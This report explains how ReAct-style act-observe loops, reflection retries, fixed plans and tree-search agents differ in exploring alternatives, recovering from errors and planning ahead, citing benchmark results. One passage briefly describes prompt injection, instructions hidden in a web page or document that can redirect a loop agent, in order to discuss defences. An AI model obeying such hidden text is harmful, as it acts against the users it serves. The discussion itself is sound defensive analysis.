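# ReAct, Reflexion and Tree-Search Agents: How They Adapt, Recover and Plan Ahead

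## What these agents are and the scales used to compare them

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions may be searches in an encyclopedia, clicks on a web page or edits to a file. Agents differ in how often the program calls the model, what text the model receives and what happens after a failure. Three papers supplied most of the basic designs. In *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, the model acts, reads the result and acts again. *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Berman and colleagues, adds a written criticism of each failed attempt before the next begins. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (2024), by Zhou, Yan and colleagues, replaces the single sequence of actions with a branching search.

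### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes text, and sometimes images, as input and produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou et al., 2026) writes this as y = LM(c), where c is the context, meaning everything the model receives as input, and y is the output. The output "go to desk 1" doesn't move anything by itself, so an agent also needs a program that recognises those words as a command, passes the command to a game, a website or a file system, and puts the reply into the next context. The game, website or file system is called the environment, and its reply is called an observation.

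The second component is called a scaffold, an architecture or a harness, among other names. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Some authors use "scaffold" for what the developer assembles beforehand and "harness" for the running program, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because the running program keeps rebuilding the scaffold. This section uses "agent design" for all of them. An agent design can be small. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the scaffold of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, takes 100 lines of Python, while the product Claude Code adds a terminal interface, a permission system and plugins.

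Yao and colleagues give the standard formal description. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. The context at that point is the history so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history cₜ. In these agents, the language model is the policy. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, so anything the agent learns during a task has to be kept in the context as text.

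Some of that text comes from the model itself. Yao and colleagues expand the set of available actions, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An output in L is a thought, such as a note that the mug must come before the lamp. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, and only adds to the context for later outputs. A trajectory is the whole sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. An attempt, which some papers call a trial or an episode, is one run at a task from its starting state.

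Agents usually observe only part of their environment, so Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, model an agent as a control system under partial observability. The agent perceives, updates its memory, reasons, acts and receives feedback in a cycle. The program in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a current implementation, runs much the same cycle. It assembles the context, calls the model, and then either runs the tool the model named or accepts the output as the finished work. After a tool call, it collects the result and checks whether the context has grown too long. The cycle ends when the model returns output instead of calling a tool, so a model that wrongly treats the task as finished loses the chance to fix its work.

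### One household task and five designs

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated household that an agent can explore entirely through text. It has six types of task, such as heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. Current models come close to completing all of it with a plain loop, according to *MemPlan* (2026), but it remains useful for explanation because every step is short enough to follow.

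The running example is the ALFWorld task "examine the mug with the desklamp", which Shinn and colleagues print in full. The agent starts in a room with a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe, a laundry hamper and a garbage can. The opening message lists the furniture but not what is on or in it. To succeed, the agent must switch on the lamp while holding the mug. Desk 1 has a mug and a desklamp, while desk 2 has another mug but no lamp. Three commands would be enough (go to desk 1, take the mug, use the lamp), but the agent has to find that out. When a command fails, the agent sees only "Nothing happens", with no reason given.

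In a single tool call, the model names one tool and its input, the program runs the tool, and the model at most turns the result into an answer. One call could show what is on desk 1, but it could not also pick up the mug and turn on the lamp.

With a fixed plan, the model writes every step before the first action. The program then carries out the steps in order, regardless of the observations.

In an act-observe loop, the model outputs one action, receives the observation and outputs the next action, often with a thought in between. Each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. ReAct uses this design.

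A retry with reflection begins when an evaluator, which may be a test, a rule or another language model call, scores an attempt as a failure. The model then writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, called a reflection. The program resets the environment and starts again with the reflection in the model's context.

In a tree search, the model proposes several next actions from the same state, an evaluator scores the states they lead to, and the program extends the promising branches. The program determines where an action leads either by taking it and later restoring the earlier state, or by using a world model, which predicts the result without taking the action.

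Real systems mix these. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, distinguish a "predefined" plan, which stays fixed, from a "sequential" one, whose remaining steps the model may rewrite after each observation. They also test a loop with a plan in its context but no mechanism to enforce it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) makes a coarser distinction, between offline planning and "planning-by-acting".

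### Three scales

This report compares the agents on three scales: variety of means, recovery and lookahead. These are not standard terms in the field, and each needs a definition that an experimenter could apply.

Variety of means is the number of different routes to the goal that a system tries once the first is blocked, within a fixed budget of actions. Suppose the experimenter removes the mug from desk 1. Taking the mug from desk 2 is a second route, and looking for a third mug on the shelves is another. Repeating "take mug 1" adds nothing to the count. Shridhar and colleagues observe that an agent without randomness tends to repeat the same wrong command, because the message after a failure contains nothing useful. They addressed this by generating alternative command sentences, which may yield a new route or only reword the old one. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance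 what makes two routes different, for instance a different object, place or tool.

Recovery is the probability of success after an error or obstacle, together with the extra actions, text or attempts needed to succeed. An agent that errs in 40 of 100 attempts and still succeeds in 10 of those 40 has a recovery rate of 0.25, regardless of how the other 60 went. Rates from ordinary runs can mislead because a strong agent may err only on the hardest tasks, which would make its recovery look poor. Planting the same error in every agent's trajectory gives a fairer comparison. If an agent recovers only after the environment is reset, the reset should be counted along with the extra actions, text and attempts, since many real actions do not permit one.

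Lookahead is how many steps ahead an agent's present choice takes into account. The length of a written plan is a poor measure, because the tenth line may have had no effect on the first action. A better test is to change something that matters only later and check whether the next action changes. For example, an agent might have already seen both desks and be standing by the bed with nothing in its hands. If it considers only the next subgoal, getting a mug, either desk will do. If it also considers the lamp, which it will use two steps later, it goes to desk 1. If changing the lamp's location to desk 2 in the agent's context makes it switch to desk 2, that is evidence of a lookahead of at least two further steps.

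The papers use their own terms, which match the scales here only loosely. In the tree-search paper, Zhou and colleagues list three shortcomings of earlier methods under the headings "flexibility", "sensibility" and "adaptability". Flexibility means considering alternative continuations from a given state, which is close to variety of means. Sensibility is the use of external observations, without which an agent can hardly notice an error. Adaptability covers using feedback to improve a plan and learning from trial and error, so it overlaps with recovery. The paper later also uses "flexibility" for how easily the search can be adjusted to different tasks and budgets. It defines "planning" as using a search algorithm, so a fixed ten-step plan would not count.

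Even in the small room, an agent can score high on one scale and low on another. Suppose a fixed plan is to go to drawer 1, open it, take the mug, go to desk 1 and use the lamp. The plan has long lookahead because its first step already serves its last. But it has no way to recover if the drawer is empty. The command to take the mug fails, the program continues to the next line, and the agent turns on the lamp without holding the mug. An act-observe loop that finds the same drawer empty can recover by trying other places until it reaches desk 1. It needs very little lookahead to do this, since it may make every choice along the way without considering the lamp.

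A loop allows the model to write a thought that plans many steps ahead but does not require it to. An agent's position on the scales therefore depends on both the model and the design, which sets what the control program makes possible or compulsory. Whether a high position amounts to goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised towards an outcome, is a separate question.

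### Oracle feedback and best-of-k

Retries and searches need some signal of whether an attempt worked. Oracle feedback is a true signal of success or failure. In the HotpotQA experiments of the tree-search paper, the environment reports whether a submitted answer is correct, and Shinn and colleagues also check answers against the stored solution between attempts. This feedback prompts another attempt after a wrong answer and prevents the agent from replacing a right one. People who ask an agent real questions rarely have the answer already. The programming experiments in both papers are closer to ordinary use, because the model writes its own tests to guide its work and the benchmark's tests score the final program.

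Best-of-k is the simplest way to spend extra computation. The program makes k independent attempts and keeps the one that an evaluator prefers. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 0.83. An oracle evaluator would achieve that success rate, picking at random would leave it at 0.3, and a fallible evaluator that is better than chance would fall between the two. Best-of-k can raise the success rate even if no attempt recovers from an error, so it is the natural control for more elaborate designs. Retrying with reflection also gives an agent several attempts, so a comparison at equal compute is needed to tell whether the reflection or the repetition improved the results.

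Oota and colleagues run this kind of control, with three independent loops and a judge that has no access to the true results. They also report pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds and so assumes an oracle. Their "search" design is similar to best-of-k. The model writes up to four complete plans, the program runs each from a fresh start, and the judge picks one trajectory. Unlike a tree search, it does not branch partway through an attempt.

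### The other test environments

Besides ALFWorld, five tests recur in this literature, and they differ in how much they can reveal about the scales.

HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a set of about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question asks for the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone who died just before an album came out, so the agent must identify the singer and then look up his earlier band.

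*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent searches and clicks to buy something that fits a written request. The agent can go back and compare items as often as its action budget allows, but the purchase ends the attempt. An automatic score measures how many of the requested attributes, options and price limits the product meets.

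HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. For each one, the model writes the body of a Python function from a description, and tests check whether the function works. This format leaves little room for long sequences of actions.

WebArena is closer to office work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) set up working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with 812 tasks and scripts that restore the starting state. They grade the outcome instead of comparing the agent's clicks with a reference solution, so an agent that succeeds by an unusual route still gets credit.

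SWE-bench tests whether an agent can resolve real issues from software projects on GitHub by changing the code. A commonly used subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 issues. According to the dataset's labels, 455 of them would take less than an hour to fix and only three would take more than four hours.

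## From a single tool call to ReAct's act-observe loop

### One call, used once

The simplest of these designs makes one tool call and uses the result once. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to do this in *Toolformer*. They started with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a second language model that answers factual questions.

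The model writes the tool call into its own text. In one example, partway through a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, it writes a calculator call with the input "400 / 1400", followed by an arrow that marks where the result goes. The program then pauses the model, runs the calculator and inserts 0.29, and the model continues with "29%".

Schick and colleagues also had to teach the model when a call is worth making. They showed it a few examples and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. Then they ran the calls and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Let L⁺ be the model's prediction error on the following text when it has both the call and the result. Let L⁻ be its error without the result, either with no call at all or with a call whose answer is missing, whichever error is lower. A call stayed in the training data if

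L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. The error gives most weight to the first token after the call (a token is a word or part of a word), and the weights fall to zero after five tokens. A call whose result mattered only a paragraph later would earn no credit, so the training selects for very short lookahead.

In their tests, Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input, because the model might otherwise keep calling tools and never produce an answer. One call was enough for completing short factual statements. The model used the question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases, and on three sets of statements it scored 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points higher than the best version of GPT-J without tools. But if the tool returned something false or useless, the model could not make a second call to check the result or try another tool.

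### A whole plan, carried out without revision

A task like the one with the mug and the desklamp needs several actions, and one approach is to have the model list them all first. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tested this in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), using GPT-3 and Codex, two early OpenAI models, in a simulated household called VirtualHome. The prompt contained one solved task and the name of a new one, such as "make breakfast", and the model wrote the steps for the new task.

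The plans read well, but only 18% were executable. Some used words that the simulator did not recognise, such as "open TV" where it expected "switch on TV". A plan also failed if it skipped a step that people take for granted, like opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Huang and colleagues had a second language model compare each step with the list of permitted actions and substitute the closest one in meaning. The planning model then received the corrected step before writing the next. These corrections, together with a solved example chosen for its similarity to the new task, raised the executable share to 79%, although human judges found the plans somewhat less correct.

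This procedure already resembles a loop, since something outside the planning model checks each step before the next one. But it checks the step against a list of permitted actions, which is the same whether or not the milk is in the fridge. Huang and colleagues deliberately ruled out trial and error, arguing that repeated attempts would extract "privileged information" from the environment, the kind of information an act-observe loop depends on.

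Fixed plans are still used, usually under the name "plan-then-execute". *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner, typically a large model, and an executor, which may be a smaller model or ordinary code. The large model may run only once, so the design can be cheap, and people can read the plan before the executor carries it out. The design also gives some protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the agent will read. A loop agent reads the page before choosing its next action, so the hidden text can redirect it. An agent with a fixed plan has already chosen its sequence of actions, though the hidden text may still end up in an email the agent was going to send anyway.

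Del Rosario and colleagues criticise the loop for "short-term thinking" and the fixed plan for rigidity. They recommend adding a step that revises the plan after a failure, which makes the design a kind of loop again, with longer intervals between decisions. Their comparison is qualitative, and it favours planning most clearly where the planner already has enough information to write a good plan. In the mug task the planner lacks that information, so a plan that names desk 1 is a guess.

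### Acting and observing without thoughts

In the next design, the agent chooses one action at a time and reads the result before choosing another. Yao and colleagues built such an agent as a comparison for ReAct, using the same solved examples with the thoughts removed. The model had to choose each action directly from the history of actions and observations.

The paper prints a run of this agent on an ALFWorld task to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent finds a knife in the second place it looks and picks it up. It then tries to clean the knife in the sink while standing at a countertop, and the environment returns "Nothing happens" because the agent needed to walk to the sink first. Instead of doing that, the agent goes to another countertop, tries to take a second knife, returns to where it found the first one, tries to take that knife again while already holding it, and goes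 back to repeat the cleaning command. It cycles through these six commands until the printed run ends.

This agent receives an observation after every action, so all it lacks to recover is a correct diagnosis of the failure. A fixed plan would have failed at the same command and moved on to the next line. The agent could try again many times in the loop, but it took the same approach each time.

On the same task, the ReAct agent first writes that it must find a knife, clean it in the sink and put it on a countertop. It then lists likely places and goes through them in order, starting with the cabinets. It finds the knife only at the eleventh place, and it passes several closed cabinets and drawers without opening them. After picking up the knife, it writes that the next step is to go to the sink and clean it, and it does so. In this pair of runs, the thoughts helped the agent keep track of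 the task but did not make its search more efficient.

### How a thought changes the next action

In ReAct's enlarged action set, A ∪ L, ordinary actions and thoughts (the outputs in L, the space of language) have different effects on the context. After an ordinary action aₜ, the context becomes

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

After a thought âₜ, it grows only by the thought itself:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The policy π(a | c) is the same as before, but the context c now includes the thought, so an action that was unlikely before the thought may be likely after it. For example, after the agent picks up a knife, "clean knife 1" and "go to sinkbasin 1" are both plausible next actions. If the agent then writes a thought about going to the sink, "go to sinkbasin 1" becomes much more plausible.

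In the ALFWorld version, a thought is a command that starts with "think:", and the program replies "OK". The model decides when to write one, and most actions have no accompanying thought. For HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, the examples put a thought before every action. Yao and colleagues note that the space of language, L, is unlimited, which would make it very hard to learn useful thoughts from scratch. They therefore use a model pretrained on large amounts of text and give it a few examples in which people typed their thoughts above their actions.

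The mug task could run as follows. The context starts with the list of furniture and the instruction to examine the mug with the desklamp. The model writes a thought that it needs to find a mug, then find and use a lamp, and that mugs are often on desks or shelves or in drawers. It outputs "go to drawer 1", and the program returns the observation that the drawer is closed. The model opens the drawer and finds no mug. The program sends the whole text back to the model, which outputs "go to desk 1". The next observation lists a credit card, a desklamp, a laptop, a mug, a pen and a pencil. The model writes that both objects are here, then takes the mug and turns on the lamp, which completes the task.

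No plan written at the start could have used that list, because the agent had not yet seen it. The loop makes the list available for every later choice, but the model still has to use it. If its thought at desk 1 mentions only the mug, then after taking the mug it may write that it now needs to look for a lamp and set off for desk 2, even though "desklamp" appears a few lines earlier in its context. That mistaken thought then stays in the context too.

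### What Yao and colleagues found in 2022

The experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For the main comparisons, Yao and colleagues gave it one to six solved examples in the prompt, depending on the test, and did not fine-tune it.

The ReAct paper tested six prompts, each combining a different pair of examples, on 134 ALFWorld games. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of the games and the best acting-only prompt in 45%. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of six prompts after seeing the scores favors lucky results as well as good prompts. ReAct averaged 57% over the six prompts, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best acting-only prompt, so its advantage doesn't depend on the selection.

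The ReAct paper then tested whether any text between the actions would work as well as ReAct's thoughts. The restricted version imitated an earlier robot system that fed descriptions of the scene back to the model. Its thoughts could only break down the goal and restate the current subgoal, not judge whether a subgoal was complete, work out what came next or suggest where an object might be. The best prompt of this kind reached 53%. The averages across prompts are closer, at 57% for ReAct and 48% for the restricted version. On the clean-knife task, the restricted agent wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, and put it on the countertop without washing it. Its next thoughts repeated that it needed to put the knife down, which it had already done.

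On WebShop, the simulated shop, ReAct bought a product meeting every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tasks, against 30.1% for acting alone. Two systems trained on human shopping sessions, one also trained with reinforcement learning, reached 29.1% and 28.7%. Human experts succeeded in 59.6%. Yao and colleagues observe that the experts looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often, so at least part of the remaining gap came from ReAct's more limited exploration.

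On HotpotQA, the model did better without tools. It answered 29.4% of the questions correctly when it reasoned in writing from memory, a method called chain-of-thought. When it could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or submit an answer, it scored 27.4% with ReAct and 25.7% when it acted without reasoning. ReAct did better than chain-of-thought at judging whether factual claims were true, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%.

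To find out why access to Wikipedia had not helped more on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 answers, half from ReAct and half from chain-of-thought, evenly split between right and wrong. They attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to reasoning errors and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. In another 29%, the prediction was right but did not match the stored answer exactly. They attributed none of ReAct's failures to invented facts, compared with 56% of chain-of-thought's. Chain-of-thought also relied on invented facts or reasoning in 14% of its correct answers, compared with 6% for ReAct.

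Reasoning errors include one that Yao and colleagues describe as frequent and specific to ReAct, where the model keeps repeating the same thoughts and actions. They suspected this was partly because the model generated text by always picking the most likely next word. The model also had difficulty finding a new line of inquiry after an uninformative search. In both cases, the agent failed to recover even though it had received an observation it could have used to notice the problem.

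More steps would not have fixed this. Yao and colleagues stopped each HotpotQA run after seven steps, and fewer than 1% of the runs that ended in a correct answer had needed all seven. Changing the method helped more. When a run reached the limit without an answer, the program discarded it, had the model answer from memory 21 times and took the most common answer. This combination scored 35.1%, compared with 33.4% for the vote alone. A rule in the program triggered the switch, at a point where the model on its own tended to repeat itself.

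### Do the gains come from the examples?

For ALFWorld, ReAct's prompt always contains solved examples of the same type of task as the test. An agent that has to clean a knife sees two examples of cleaning something. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argue that this similarity explains the agent's success and that the thoughts contribute little. They took ReAct's published code, changed only the solved examples, and ran it with newer models. They tested each version of the examples on 134 games with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Instruct, and on 60 games with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

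One version moved all the thoughts to the beginning of each example, so thinking no longer alternated with acting. Another replaced the thoughts with placebos, stock phrases that contain no information about the task. A third changed the names of objects in the examples to synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept the original names. In the harshest version, both examples came from a different type of task.

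Success rates on ALFWorld in the experiments of Verma and colleagues, in per cent:

| Model | Original examples | Thoughts moved to the front | Placebo thoughts | Synonyms | Examples of another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 6.6 |

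The evidence against alternating thoughts and actions is fairly strong. All three OpenAI models improved by 17 to 20 percentage points when the thoughts came first, while Claude 3 Opus succeeded in four fewer games out of 60. The evidence that the models depend on similar examples is even stronger. With examples from another task type, no model succeeded in more than 6.6% of games, even though the tasks share most of their commands. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the task was to put away two objects and its examples showed how to put away only one.

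The evidence on whether the content of thoughts matters is more mixed than Verma and colleagues conclude. Placebos made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and appeared to help GPT-4. But with placebos, Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four with the original examples, dropped from 34 successes in 60 games to 18. A model may have to be good enough to act on its thoughts before their content can help it. Verma and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an invalid action, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 80%. Yao and colleagues describe a failing ALFWorld run that succeeded after a person deleted one false sentence from a thought and added a hint to another. Although this is a single case, it shows that the content of a thought can determine the outcome.

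In all of these experiments, the agent still acts, observes the result and chooses again in a loop, and only the text of the examples varies. The critique therefore applies to what Yao and colleagues said about thoughts, and to how far their scores would carry over to unfamiliar tasks. These experiments don't show how much an agent gains from observing the results of its actions. Testing that would require withholding the observations or fixing the plan in advance.

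The dependence on examples also seems to come more from the models of that period than from the design. The grid experiments described next put 13 newer models in a loop with no solved examples, and the best of them completed every task. The results are not directly comparable with those from ALFWorld, because the grid tasks are very different, with four possible moves and an exact description of the required output. But the grid experiments do show that a loop can work without solved examples.

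### How varied the means of recent agents are

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, place an agent on a grid where it can see only which directions are open from its current cell. Some cells hold tasks, and completing one may require completing others first. The agent learns about a task by stepping on its cell, and must complete a particular goal task within a limited number of moves. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so the model can't use general knowledge to guess what comes next or where to look. The prompt follows ReAct's loop, but in the basic version the model is told to reply with a single move and no written thought.

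The study separates two things an agent must do. Exploration means visiting new cells to find out what is there, and exploitation means going back to a known task once it is ready, meaning the agent can now complete it. For every move, Park and colleagues work out which cells are sensible targets. If no known task is ready, these are the unvisited cells next to explored ground. If the goal is ready, it is the only sensible target. If some other task is ready, the agent may reasonably go there or explore further. A move that brings the agent no closer to any sensible target is an error.

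This rule would miss an agent that paces between two targets, because every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore keep a second score, which starts again whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e is the number of times it uses a connection between cells after the first two uses, and n is the number of times it visits a cell after the first two visits. When there are several targets, a move that increases S is also an error. An agent can enter a dead end and come back without penalty, but it is penalized for entering again. The measure doesn't assume a best route, so two agents with different strategies can both avoid errors.

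Across the 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.947), compared with less than 1% for exploitation errors. This is partly because an agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found. But it also means that the weaker agents failed mostly because they didn't look in new places, and seldom because they lacked skill in using what they had already found.

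Agents with the same success rate can explore differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every task and explored to a similar extent for about the first half of each run. After that, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to head straight for known targets, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept stepping into unvisited cells along the way. In one case, two paths to a target had the same length, and Claude Opus 4.6 took the one it already knew. If the experimenters had blocked a path late in the run, the agent that had seen more of the map might have had more alternatives. Park and colleagues did not test this, so their finding doesn't show how many alternatives the agents would have tried.

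Park and colleagues greatly improved the results of weaker models with a small addition to the agent, a program that kept a summary of its observations. The summary listed visited cells, reachable cells not yet visited, and tasks ready to complete, all of which was information already in the context. With 27 runs in each condition, GPT-4.1's successes rose from 17 (63.0%) to 25 (92.6%), and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Much of the apparent lack of variety in these models came from difficulty keeping track of what they had not yet tried.

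An experiment with noisy measurements supports the same conclusion. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory budget to spend on testing new candidates or re-testing promising ones. Three of the models spent most of it on re-testing. Karim and Keon attributed this to a shortage of new candidates that the models rated as worth trying. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing and, on real protein data, led two of them to much better final choices.

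Other studies also find that agents settle too early. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripted strategies beat language models on every task and at every budget. When asked to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, the models often found a minor peak and spent most of their remaining queries near it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore ALFWorld and two other environments without a task, and measured the share of important places, objects and states they discovered. Reinforcement learning aimed at completing tasks reduced that share from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Training an agent to complete tasks can therefore make it explore less widely, at least in a model of this size.

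How much repetition a study finds also depends on how it counts. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) classes an ALFWorld run as looping if the agent repeats an action five times in a row, or if a single action makes up half of its steps. By that rule, the acting-only agent with the knife was not looping, because it rotated through six different commands. A separate criterion, eight or more redundant return visits, would probably catch it. Counting only the number of different commands would have made the agent's behavior look more varied than it was.

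### Where the loop stands on the three scales

A fixed plan permits only the route that the planner chose. In the act-observe loop, an agent whose route is blocked can try every alternative, but it can also repeat the failed command until its budget runs out. How many alternatives it tries depends mostly on the model, and to a considerable extent on whether the program records what remains untried.

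The loop's clearest advantage over a single call or a fixed plan is that it recovers better from errors, because the agent sees the result of each action and can still respond to it. But no part of the basic loop identifies errors or prevents the agent from choosing the same action again, and the repetitive runs of 2022 show that an observation may help little if the model misreads it. The agent also has to recover before the attempt ends. A WebShop agent that notices a wrong size after clicking "buy" can't correct it.

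ReAct's design contributes least to lookahead, because the program prompts the model for only one action at a time. A thought may still set out several steps. For example, the ReAct agent wrote at the start that the knife would need cleaning, and it later went to the sink. This is weak evidence of lookahead, because the agent wrote a new reminder just before going there. Its first action, walking to cabinet 1, would have made as much sense if the task had been to find a knife and leave it dirty.

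## Noticing and repairing errors within one attempt

Recovery within an act-observe loop has five stages. The error has to leave a trace the agent can observe, and the agent has to notice it, find the cause, choose another course of action and check that the repair worked. Several experiments from 2026 measure some of these stages separately, with recovery rates from about 80% to almost zero.

### The stages of recovery

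A phone company's agent might switch on roaming for a different line from the one the customer named, an error of the kind described in *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026). The tool returns a success message because it carried out the agent's command. To notice the error, the agent has to compare the line in its command with the line the customer named, since the mismatch is the only sign that something went wrong.

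The agent then has to find the cause. If it wrongly concludes that the command had no effect, it may switch on roaming for the same line again. It should instead switch roaming off for the wrong line and on for the right one. Finally, it can check the repair by looking up both lines' settings.

An agent can get stuck at any stage, as the acting-only agent with the knife did at finding the cause.

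### What detection is worth

A short calculation shows how much depends on noticing. Let p be the probability that a step succeeds, d the probability that the agent notices a failed step, and r the probability that it can repair a failure it has noticed. If the agent gets one chance to repair each failure, a step ends well with probability

q = p + (1 − p) × d × r

and a task of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. This assumes that the steps are independent and that any unrepaired failure ruins the task.

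If each step of a ten-step task succeeds with probability p = 0.9, an agent that never repairs errors completes about 35% of tasks. If the agent can retry each failure it notices once, with the same chance of success, it completes about 75% of tasks when it notices 80% of failures. When it notices only 20%, it completes about 43%, just eight percentage points more than with no repair. The gap between the two agents that retry widens in longer tasks, where they complete 57% and 18% of tasks with 20 steps.

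Noticing a failure helps only if the agent can also repair it. An agent that notices 80% of its failures but can repair only 30% of those completes about 45% of the ten-step tasks, hardly more than the agent that misses most of its failures.

In real runs, a wrong value at the second step can spoil several later ones, and a retry based on the same mistaken belief will probably fail again. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that additional scaffolding does not consistently make agents more reliable. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that another chance to act helps only if the agent notices the failure and can repair it.

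### Errors with and without a message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice faults in their tools. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which agents operate simulated services such as a file system, a travel-booking site and a trading platform. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models, one reasoning and one ordinary version from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In most trials, a program disturbed one tool call by returning a timeout, reporting the tool as unavailable, rejecting a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or letting the call succeed but altering the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60%.

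The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, and the type of message made almost no difference. They did so in 58.8% of trials with an altered result. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. A language model judged from the agent's next message whether it had noticed a fault, so an agent that noticed one without mentioning it was counted as missing it.

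Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, varied whether a tool fault produces an error message and whether it disappears when the agent tries again. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has one version without a fault and four with different kinds of fault. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted an agent as recovering if it retried after a temporary fault, found another route around a permanent one, or stopped when no route existed.

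Average recovery rates of the nine models, in per cent, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Well-formed but wrong result | 27.7 | 17.6 |

An agent can repair a temporary fault by calling the tool again, whether or not it sees an error message. The drop of almost 54 percentage points therefore comes mainly from agents failing to notice the fault. The drop for permanent faults is smaller, partly because agents do badly on those even with an error message.

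Warning the agent in its prompt that tools may fail can help. The prompt used by Zhu and colleagues gave this warning, asked the agent to consider whether each result was coherent, and explained when to stop. When tools had temporary faults that gave no error message, it raised task success from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kraishan added a single line asking the agent to check briefly after each call whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference to detection in the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 that received it. The longer prompt may have worked better because it explained what to look for and how to respond. ToolMaze's wrong results also include physical impossibilities and internal contradictions, which may be easier to spot than a number that is 20% too high.

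### From noticing to a different course

In Kraishan's trials, agents recovered 55.6% of the time when they treated the result as a problem and 55.7% of the time when they did not. These rates combine different kinds of fault. Agents often missed altered results, but these faults changed only what the agent read, and Kraishan measured recovery by the final state of the environment, so an agent could miss the fault and still count as recovered. Among faults of the same kind, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, though the association weakened once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

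The reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than the ordinary versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was about the same. A different next action may count towards variety of means, but it doesn't help much if the agent has misunderstood what went wrong.

Some faults are also harder to recover from once the agent has noticed them. A retry is enough for a timeout, but an agent that has permanently lost a tool must find another route or accept that there isn't one. This probably explains most of the difference between 81.4% and 38.1% in ToolMaze, since both kinds of fault produce an error message. Kraishan found a similar pattern, in which only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, compared with 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs.

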